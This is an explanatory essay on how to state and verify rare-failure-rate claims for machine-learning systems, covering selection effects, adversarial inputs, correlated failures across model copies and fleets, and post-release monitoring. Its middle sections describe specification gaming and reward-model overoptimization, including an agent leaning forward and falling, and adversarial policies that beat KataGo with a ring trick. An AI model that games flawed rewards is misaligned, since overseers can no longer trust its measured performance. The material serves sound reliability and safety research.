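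Measures of safety also vary with the seed. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small model trained on the same data had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), training a model to change its style also raised the share of stereotyped answers by 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points across three seeds.

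On some tasks, training runs fall into two distinct groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that some models trained on addition could handle longer sums than those in their training data, while others trained the same way handled them poorly. An average over all the runs would describe neither group well.

Experimenters can separate the sources of variation by changing one at a time. *SHARD* (2026) held a fine-tuned model fixed and generated five responses to each prompt, which measures variation from sampling but not variation between training runs. *LODESTAR* (2026) repeated a training run with the same seed and data, and the score changed by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recording the seed therefore isn't always enough to reproduce a model exactly, partly because computers may add numbers in a different order each time. The standard deviation of the score was 0.005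 across three seeds for ordering the training questions.

Most of these experiments had too few training runs to find a rare bad one. If one run in 100 produces a bad model, three runs have a 97% chance of including no bad model, and fifty have a 61% chance. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs are bad would take 299 runs without a bad one. Someone buying a single model can avoid those runs by testing that model in the conditions where it will be used.

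### Reading a theorem

Suppose a theorem promises that a detector's expected failure rate is at most 10⁻⁶. A buyer can work out what this means for one released detector in three steps:

1. Mark each random element that the probability or average covers. In this theorem, they are the training data, the seed and the next frame.
2. Mark what is fixed at deployment. The training data and the seed are fixed, and only the next frame is still random.
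3. Restate the promise for the released model without averaging over anything fixed. If the average over training runs is at most 10⁻⁶, no more than one run in ten can produce a detector with a failure rate above 10⁻⁵, because those runs alone would otherwise push the average over 10⁻⁶. Before training, there was therefore at least a 90% chance of getting a detector with a rate of 10⁻⁵ or less.

The buyer can't tell from the theorem alone whether the released detector is one of the good ones, but can check by testing it on about 300,000 independent frames from the distribution that the theorem assumes. If the detector doesn't fail on any of them, the buyer can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that distribution is below 10⁻⁵, whatever data and seed the developer used. If the developer retrains the detector, the buyer has to repeat the test.

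## Judging a failure rate when inputs are selected

A buyer who tests a detector on 300,000 random frames learns how often it fails on such frames, but learns little about frames that somebody chose. Suppose a detector fails on one random frame in a million because it never recognises a person in one brand of reflective jacket. The failure probability of 10⁻⁶ is correct for random frames, but anyone who wears that jacket is in danger whenever they step in front of the vehicle, and anyone who discovers the fault can reproduce it at will.

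A selected input is one that an adversary, a search or an optimizer chooses. An adversary wants the system to fail, and adapts when the developer fixes a fault. A search checks many candidates to find one with a certain property. For example, testers search for failures, and a company might generate 100 chatbot replies and send the customer the one that a scoring program rates highest.

A system's own optimization can also steer it into unusual situations. The delivery vehicle's planner compares possible paths and takes the one that looks best. If the detector misses an obstacle on a short path, that path looks clear, so the planner is more likely to choose it. The vehicle therefore encounters the detector's errors more often than it would on randomly chosen paths, even though nobody intends a collision.

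### A bound for limited selection

Suppose the planner considers n random paths, and each has probability p of being one on which the vehicle would fail. The planner can choose a failing path only if there is at least one among the n. For independent paths, the earlier formula for the frames of a trip therefore gives

probability that the selected path fails ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The bound holds for any selection rule, even one written by an enemy who knows exactly which paths fail. The enemy would reach the bound by picking a failing path whenever the candidates included one. At p = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.01% for 100 candidates, 1% for 10,000 and 63% for a million. For ten million it is 99.995%, which is too high to be useful. If the candidates are not independent, the bound is np, as before.

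Selection therefore makes a failure-rate target much harder to verify. To keep the failure probability below 10⁻⁶ after choosing among 10,000 candidates, the rate for a random candidate must be below about 10⁻¹⁰. Showing that with 95% confidence would take 30 billion random tests without a failure.

The bound also requires that the candidates come from the reference distribution. Someone who rewrites a question after each reply and tries again is no longer drawing from that distribution, so counting the attempts gives no bound.

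### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a design that deliberately limits selection. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by how well they are expected to achieve its goal. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1%.

This makes no action more than 1 ÷ q times as likely as under the base distribution. By the density-ratio bound, if a random action from that distribution fails with probability p, the quantilizer's action fails with probability at most p ÷ q. With p = 10⁻⁶ and q = 1%, the limit is 10⁻⁴, the same as for choosing the best of 100 random candidates. An agent that always takes the best action it can find has no such limit.

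The same reasoning applies to any kind of harm, even one the designers forgot to include in the goal. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution. The main weaknesses it gives are that the guarantee depends heavily on the choice of base distribution and that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make repeated decisions. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps, each with a 10% base probability. The whole plan has a base probability of 10⁻⁶, but an agent that uses a 0.1-quantilizer at each step might follow it every time.

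*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent picks at random among states with a high observed reward, and its average loss is close to zero if corrupted states are a small enough share of the total.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. Each agent received a flawed score. In the hopping task, the score rewarded a robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize it did so and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizing agents on the true objective in all three tasks. But only one of them, a 0.01-quantilizer in the hopping task, did substantially better than an agent that imitated the recordings. In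 the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied to only one of the three tasks, a pinball game, so the experiments are weak evidence for the theory.

### Why rare failures can be close to ordinary inputs

The bound for limited selection assumes random candidates, but an attacker or an optimizer can take an ordinary input and move it toward a failure. When inputs have many dimensions, a small change may be enough to reach one.

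Suppose an input has 10,000 values, like the pixels of a 100 × 100 greyscale image, and each value is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The input's length, the square root of the sum of its squared values, is almost always close to 100. Suppose also that the system fails on every input that lies more than 4.75 units from the centre in a given direction. These inputs fill a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) and have a total probability of 10⁻⁶.

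An input's position along any one direction is a standard normal value, usually between −2 and 2. An ordinary input is therefore, on average, about 4.75 units from the boundary, which is less than 5% of the input's length. If the move to the boundary is spread evenly over all the pixels, each changes by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation. The move has to be in the right direction, because a random move of the same length would typically bring the input only about 0.05 units closer to the boundary, so adding random noise to images would almost never reveal the fault.

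The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a standard result, implies that at least half of all inputs lie within 4.75 units of any failure set with a probability of 10⁻⁶, whatever its shape. Making failures a thousand times rarer, at 10⁻⁹, increases that distance only to 6.0.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found the same effect in trained networks in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as "Adversarial Spheres"). They placed points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained a network to tell which sphere a point was on. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ on its error rate. But they did find errors when they searched by moving points along the sphere, step by step, towards a wrong answer. The nearest error found was on average 0.18 from a random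 point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved a limit that applies to any model of this data. If a model misclassifies a small share of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) ÷ √(number of dimensions).

In 500 dimensions, the geometric limit on the distance from ordinary points to errors is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of 10⁻⁶. The trained networks came close to this limit, so the only way to move their errors much further from ordinary points was to make far fewer of them.

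Not every model has such errors on the spheres. A simpler network in the same study learned a perfect boundary from unlimited training data. When trained on only a million points, the same design made no errors in 20 million tests, but one can prove from its weights that errors exist. The paper estimates their rate at 10⁻²⁰ in one passage and 10⁻¹¹ in another. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a nearly perfect classifier for the two spheres that is robust to small changes in the input.

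Real images are a less certain case. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set containing 1% of images of handwritten digits, and the average distance from an image to that set was 6.59. An ordinary network misclassified only 0.7% of the digits, yet the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3. Geometry therefore didn't force this network's errors to be so close to the images, and better training might move them away without reducing their number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, since real data may have much more structure than a uniform sphere.

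### Failures that random testing misses

A search can find rare failures even if it uses only inputs that could occur naturally. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. It fell in about one of every 110,000 episodes, and whether it fell depended on its starting posture. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the humanoid's entire training used.

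The researchers trained a second network to predict falls, using records from earlier in the agent's training because the finished agent fell too rarely to learn from. Their search drew many random starting postures, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The median search took 33 episodes. For a simulated racing car, the search found a crash in 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

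The humanoid result fits the bound for limited selection. To raise the chance of a fall from one in 110,000 to one in 33, the search had to consider at least about 3,300 postures for each one it ran. This took little computation because the predictor is much faster than the simulator. A planner or an attacker with a similar predictor could reach the same failures with as little computation.

Finding a fall in 33 episodes doesn't mean the humanoid falls once in every 33 episodes of ordinary use. Uesato and colleagues estimated the ordinary rate by using the predictor for importance sampling. They needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. Both uses of the predictor depend on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures. The search could miss a new kind of failure, so the agent could still fail even if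 the search finds nothing.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019 and, as far as anyone knows, had not exploited a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, or adversary, specifically to beat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

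The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%.

KataGo looks ahead before it moves, and its developers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. The adversary won all 1,048 games against a version with no search and 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version with 4,096 visits per move, which already plays well beyond human strength. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Its failure rate against ordinary opponents did not predict these losses, because ordinary opponents almost never deliberately create the positions the adversary exploits.

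KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from such positions. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against one new version at 32 visits. After further training against the new versions, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on specially chosen positions, which had run longer by then. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

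| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defended program used 4,096 visits, but it had needed less than 5% as much computation as the program it attacked. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring trick, which human players easily learn to avoid. Another attack, of a new kind, led the December 2023 version to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

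Training against a known attack worked well and took little computation, so a developer who tests only known attacks will get an encouraging result. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

### Optimizing a learned score

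Selection can also favor options whose scores are too high. Developers of chatbots often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and then optimize the chatbot for a high score. The reply with the highest score is likely to be overrated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated.

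Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case. Suppose the score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Then

expected true quality = score × Var(X) ÷ [Var(X) + Var(Z)].

If quality and error vary equally, half of any high score is error. Taking the best of 1,000 replies would raise the score by about 4.6 standard deviations of true quality, but would raise true quality by only 2.3.

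In this simple case, more selection always brings some improvement. Gao and colleagues found that real reward models behave worse. To avoid paying for human judgments, they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized replies for a smaller model's score, the gold score rose at first and then fell. For choosing the best of n replies, the gold score followed

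gold score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n.

Here d² is the KL divergence of the selected replies from ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

In a course on training with human feedback, Lambert describes the same pattern in practice. The training score keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline, so someone who watches only the training score would miss the decline.

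Recent work has measured how much more data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K),

where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. This fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for human judges. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. Allowing K to grow much faster than ln M brings little further benefit and risks over-optimization.

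However, a limit on KL divergence gives only a loose bound on the probability of rare failures. Choosing the best of 10,000 replies gives a KL divergence of 8.2 nats. If a random reply fails with probability 10⁻⁶, a bound that uses only this divergence allows a failure probability of 64% after selection. Knowing that there were 10,000 random candidates lowers the bound to 1%. Developers who select replies this way should therefore report the number of candidates as well as the divergence. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, so developers who use it have no candidate count to report.

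A reward model's average accuracy is also the wrong measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the model has to be reliable on the replies that optimization will select, which may be rare in its test data. One remedy is to lower the score of unusual replies, where the reward model is more likely to be wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses such a penalty when choosing the best of many replies. This can work only if the penalty is large for the replies that the model scores too highly.

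### How limited real adversaries are

Developers may reply that real adversaries have much less power than these experiments gave them. Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's network freely and used more than 2,200 days of graphics-processor time. A vandal on the street can't send test images to the delivery vehicle's detector or adjust individual pixels, and the operator may notice repeated attempts. Uesato and colleagues mention several papers that question whether protecting classifiers against tiny changes to images has practical value.

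This is a good reply if the limits are real, but they can be weaker than they look. Without further training, the adversary trained against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring trick from game records and won over 90% of online games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without using a computer. Other people have since beaten several programs in the same way. Finding the weakness took a lot of effort but using it afterwards took almost none, so an estimate of an adversary's budget should include everyone who might search for a failure and publish it.

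The reply also does not cover a system's own optimization. The delivery vehicle's planner uses the detector's output on every trip, so it has enough access to favour the detector's mistakes.

### What should replace the average rate

An average failure rate is appropriate when chance determines the inputs, as with weather, or when users neither know nor care where the faults are. Otherwise, a claim about the failure rate should describe how the inputs are selected.

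| Source of the input | What the claim should state | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The average failure rate | Random tests |
| A choice among n random candidates | The largest n, and the bound np | Random tests and an enforced limit on n |
| A search or optimizer that learns from results | A search budget | Independent searches with at least that budget |
| An adversary with known limits | A threat model and a success rate | Attacks by testers with at least the same access |
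| An adversary or optimizer without reliable limits | Which inputs can never cause a failure | A worst-case proof |

A search budget should be in units that the developer can enforce or at least estimate, such as the number of paths the planner may compare or the computation needed to train an adversary. Tseng and colleagues, for example, define one kind of robustness by how much computation it takes to train an opponent that wins. The budget in a claim needs regular review because computation gets cheaper and search methods improve.

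A threat model sets out what the adversary wants, what they can see and change, and how many attempts they get. It is then natural to measure the failure rate per campaign, counting all of an adversary's attempts together. If testers run 300 independent campaigns within the stated limits and none succeeds, the success probability is below 1% per campaign with 95% confidence. This bound covers only adversaries no more skilled than the testers. The testers must also be free to adapt to the final version of the system, since KataGo had a perfect record against the old adversary but later lost to an adapted one.

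A worst-case proof is the right goal when even one failure would be intolerable and nobody can limit the search for failures. It covers every input in a defined set, however the input was chosen. Randomized smoothing nearly achieves this for small changes to an image, but because it relies on random samples, there is a small chance that its guarantee is wrong. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) offers another method, though for the two-spheres data its guarantee covers smaller changes than the best possible classifier could tolerate.

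Proofs are easier for simple components. Engineers might prove that the delivery vehicle's safety monitor sends a brake command for every sensor reading that shows an object within two metres. No adversary could then find such a reading that fails to trigger the command. But an adversary could still look for an object that the sensor doesn't detect, so the claim about the whole vehicle would also need a threat model for the sensor.

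## Accounting for many copies of the same model

Anyone who finds an object that one delivery vehicle's sensor can't detect can use it against every vehicle with the same sensor. Copies of a model also share faults when no one is attacking them, and the failure rate of a single vehicle isn't enough to determine how many will fail at the same time.

Suppose 100,000 vehicles drive around the clock, and each fails an average of 10⁻⁶ times per hour. The fleet averages 0.1 failures per hour, whether or not the failures are independent. If the vehicles fail independently, one fails about every ten hours. If they fail only from a single cause that affects them all, all 100,000 fail at once about every million hours, or 114 years.

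| Failures that affect the whole fleet | Expected failures per year | Chance of a year with no failures | Chance that the whole fleet fails together in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 876 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1% | 876 | Almost zero | 0.009% |
| All | 876 | 99.1% | 0.9% |

Hospitals would care which row is true, because they can treat 876 injured people over a year but not 100,000 in an hour. An insurer with unlimited reserves might not care. If the last row is true, the operator would probably have a perfect record for decades before the disaster.

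### The beta-factor model

A common-mode failure is the failure of several units from one shared cause. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits to Fleming and describes as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508. It splits each unit's failure rate λ into two parts:

λ = λ(independent) + λ(shared), and β = λ(shared) ÷ λ.

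A shared failure affects every unit in the group. Suppose a safety function has two units, each of which fails on one demand in 1,000, and β is 10%. The probability that both fail is

(0.9 × 10⁻³)² + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴,

which is about 100 times the 10⁻⁶ that independence would give. Nearly all of it comes from the shared part, so adding a third unit would hardly help.

In a large fleet, many shared causes affect more than one vehicle but not all of them. A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a more detailed model for such cases. The model's alpha factors give the probability that a failure event affects exactly one unit, exactly two, and so on. Analysts can estimate them by counting past events. According to the handbook, the beta factor is still useful when data on shared failures are scarce.

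### Estimating the shared part for identical models

An operator can start by using the incident log to estimate what share of vehicle failures came from events that affected more than one vehicle. Suppose the log contains 100 events, of which 97 affected one vehicle, two affected two vehicles each, and one affected fifty. The shared events were 3% of the total, but they caused 54 of the 151 vehicle failures, or 36%. Without the largest event, the share would be 4%, so a log this short gives a very uncertain estimate.

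The operator can also consider how many vehicles might meet the trigger of each known fault at about the same time, since identical deterministic models all fail on the same inputs. A fallen scooter might affect the few vehicles on one street, while the first snow of winter might affect every vehicle in a city, and a faulty software update might affect the whole fleet.

Engineers sometimes use expert scores for causes of failure that have never occurred. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) adapts a hardware method that scores a system's defences, such as diversity, separation and testing, and converts the total into β. The hardware version can't give a β above about 0.3. The software version allows values from 0.001 to 0.999, because identical programs may share nearly all their failures.

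In their example, a reactor shutdown system has eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions. About 43% of a processor's software failure probability comes from failures of all eight, 57% from failures of both processors in one division, and only 0.3% from failures of one processor alone. These figures were calculated from chosen scores and weights, not from observed failures. Delivery vehicles are spread across different streets, so the share of their failures that affect many vehicles at once could be much lower. But an operator who claims a low share should have to explain what keeps the vehicles from meeting the same trigger together.

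### Why copies make poor backups

Suppose a delivery vehicle has two computers that run the same detector on the same frames, and it brakes if either one reports an obstacle. The detector misses one obstacle in 1,000. Both copies miss the same obstacles, so the pair also misses one in 1,000. The second computer protects the vehicle if the first one breaks, but not if the detector is wrong. A second camera at a different angle might help, because the copies would then receive different inputs.

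Instead of running copies of one program, a system can run several separately written versions and take a majority vote of their outputs. This is called N-version programming, and it is the option Butler and Finelli examined. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why we shouldn't expect the versions to fail independently.

Let θ(x) be the share of all the versions that programmers might write that would fail on input x. If two versions are chosen independently, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

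probability that both fail = Σ θ(x)² · P(x) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the probability we would get if the versions failed independently. The variance is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard, so even versions written in complete isolation tend to fail together on the harder inputs.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails independently on 10% of those and never on the rest. One version fails at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. Two fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, whereas the rate would be 10⁻⁶ if their failures were independent across all inputs. A majority vote of three versions fails at a rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, so voting removes 72% of a single version's failures, compared with 99.7% under full independence. On inputs where most versions fail, voting is worse than using a single version.

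### Versions written by people and by machines

Knight and Leveson reported a large test of the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

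The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited.

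Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one application and that their result doesn't mean N-version programming never works. Debugging may also affect independence. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They varied the agent software, the model and the programming language. 48 versions passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these versions failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

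Voting still reduced failures. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three versions failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures, but a million tests without a failure establish only that the failure probability is below 3 × 10⁻⁶, with 95% confidence.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested code from twelve language models on 224 problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

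### Different language models with the same wrong answers

A company might use one provider's model to check another's, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
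|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 12.7% |
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Comparing two models' answers reveals an error if they give different wrong answers, but at the rate in the second row, it would miss the 60% of shared errors where the wrong answers match. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies, so replacing two mediocre models with two better ones reduces errors but may make the remaining ones harder to detect. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate a system's diversity.

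Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. They then simulated up to 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

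*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a related objection to many such measurements. If some questions are hard for all models, the models will agree more than their average accuracies predict, even with no other connection between them. The resulting joint failures are just as dangerous, but adding another provider won't help much with questions that every model gets wrong.

### Two Waymo incidents

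On 11 December 2023, a Waymo taxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) says that neither taxi had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor. Because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions, the software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move.

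The two taxis shared the faulty prediction software and met the same unusual object. Waymo had driven just over ten million miles by the time of the recall, which potentially covered 444 vehicles, according to THV11's *Waymo issues recall after 2 of its vehicles strike the same pickup*. If such collisions happened independently, once every five million miles, the chance of another within ten minutes would be only about 0.04%, even with all 444 vehicles driving at 25 miles per hour.

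The second incident involved far more vehicles. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo had about 1,000 taxis, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the taxis treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

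The taxis all faced the same power cut, followed the same rule for when to ask for help, and relied on the same staff to answer. Axios reports that the outage also affected mobile networks. The safety researcher Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

A backlog can form when many taxis ask for help at once. Suppose staff can answer 300 requests an hour and normally receive 100. In a power cut, 1,000 taxis each reach 20 dark signals an hour and ask for help at 5% of them, which makes 1,000 requests an hour. After six minutes, about 100 requests have arrived and staff have answered 30, leaving 70 taxis waiting. The last in the queue will wait another 14 minutes. Tests of one taxi at a time would never produce this queue, because staff would answer each request promptly.

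Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped taxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the streets might require moving particular vehicles first. Under a claim that covers only collisions, each stationary taxi would count as a success, even if together they blocked an ambulance.

### How much evidence a fleet provides

Related failures also reduce the information in a fleet's record. If the correlation between any two of n observations is ρ, they give an average about as precise as

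n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent observations. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same language model. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

For 1,000 vehicles that drive for the same hour with a correlation of 0.01, the formula gives 1,000 ÷ 10.99, or about 91 independent vehicle-hours. For 100,000 vehicles it gives just under 100, and no fleet could exceed 100. A correlation of 0.01 is very high for rare failures. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, it means that when one vehicle fails, each of the others has about a 1% chance of failing in the same hour, 10,000 times the usual chance.

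This formula describes the precision of an average, so it doesn't give a confidence bound for a record without failures. For such a record, the operator should bound individual and shared failures separately. Suppose the 100,000 vehicles drive for 30 hours without a failure, or 3.0 million vehicle-hours. If all failures are independent, the 95% upper bound is 10⁻⁶ per vehicle-hour. But a cause that affects the whole fleet has had only 30 hours to occur, so the bound on its rate is about 0.1 per hour.

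Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁶ per hour would take 3.0 million hours, or about 340 years, whatever the size of the fleet. Operating in more cities provides partly separate trials for local causes such as storms and power cuts, but not for a faulty update that reaches every city at once. Evidence about such causes has to come mainly from engineering analysis and deliberate tests, such as simulating a power cut with every vehicle connected to the real support staff.

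### One repair for every copy

Sharing a model also has an advantage, because a single repair can fix every copy faster than anyone could correct a misconception in every human driver. Waymo began installing new software nine days after the Phoenix collisions, and by day 32 it had updated its entire fleet.

Suppose a fault causes 10⁻⁶ failures per vehicle-hour among the 100,000 vehicles, and a repair reaches all of them 32 days after the first failure. About 77 more failures occur in that time, for a total of 78. Now suppose the fleet uses ten different models, each in 10,000 vehicles and each with its own fault of the same severity, repaired 32 days after that model's first failure. The expected total is 87, and the developers have to find and repair ten faults instead of one. If failures arrive one at a time, the shared model is slightly safer and much easier to maintain.

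The comparison reverses when every vehicle encounters the trigger for a fault at once. All 100,000 vehicles with the shared model would fail before anyone could repair it, while a fault in one of the ten models would stop only 10,000. Diversity helps most against sudden, widespread triggers, provided that the models don't share the fault. Fast updates can also cause widespread failures, since a bad update can reach every vehicle as quickly as a good one.

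### Figures to add to the claim

A claim about a fleet should include the rate per vehicle and several other figures:

1. The number of copies in use at the busiest time, and the expected number of failures per year across all of them.
2. The estimated share of failures from common causes, with the method behind the estimate.
3. The largest number of copies that one cause could affect, and what limits it. Separate software versions might be such a limit, but separate cities would not be if they all receive updates together.
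4. An upper limit on the probability of a large joint failure, such as "less than a 0.1% chance per year that more than 100 vehicles fail within the same hour".
5. The number of calendar hours behind the evidence, as well as the number of vehicle-hours.
6. The capacity of shared services, such as remote support, compared with the demand if every vehicle in a city needed help at once.
7. The time needed to stop or repair every copy after the first failure.

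The fourth figure needs its own definition of failure. One vehicle stopping safely for 14 minutes might be acceptable, but 100 vehicles doing so on the same streets could be a serious failure of the fleet.

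## Checking the claim after release

Once the delivery company releases its vehicle, real trips can contradict the claim that it fails on fewer than one trip in a million. Checking the claim takes four steps:

1. Record exposure in the claim's own unit. For a rate per trip, this means counting all trips, including uneventful ones, by software version and by conditions such as heavy rain.
2. Record failures as the claim defines them, and near misses as well.
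3. Watch for changes in the inputs and in the correct responses to them.
4. Decide before release which results will withdraw the claim.

Salako and Muhammad describe a log that stores every decision a safety monitor makes, along with the software version, the sensor data and the driving conditions. Someone then has to judge whether each decision was right. If the monitor lets the vehicle continue, later recordings usually show whether that was right. If it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may or may not have been necessary, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it.

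### Why waiting for failures is slow

Suppose the failure rate rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per trip. The company then needs about 300,000 trips, or 25 days with fifty vehicles, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At the old rate, the chance over the same period is 26%. Exactly one failure is more likely at the old rate (22%) than at the new one (15%), so a single failure doesn't show that the rate has risen.

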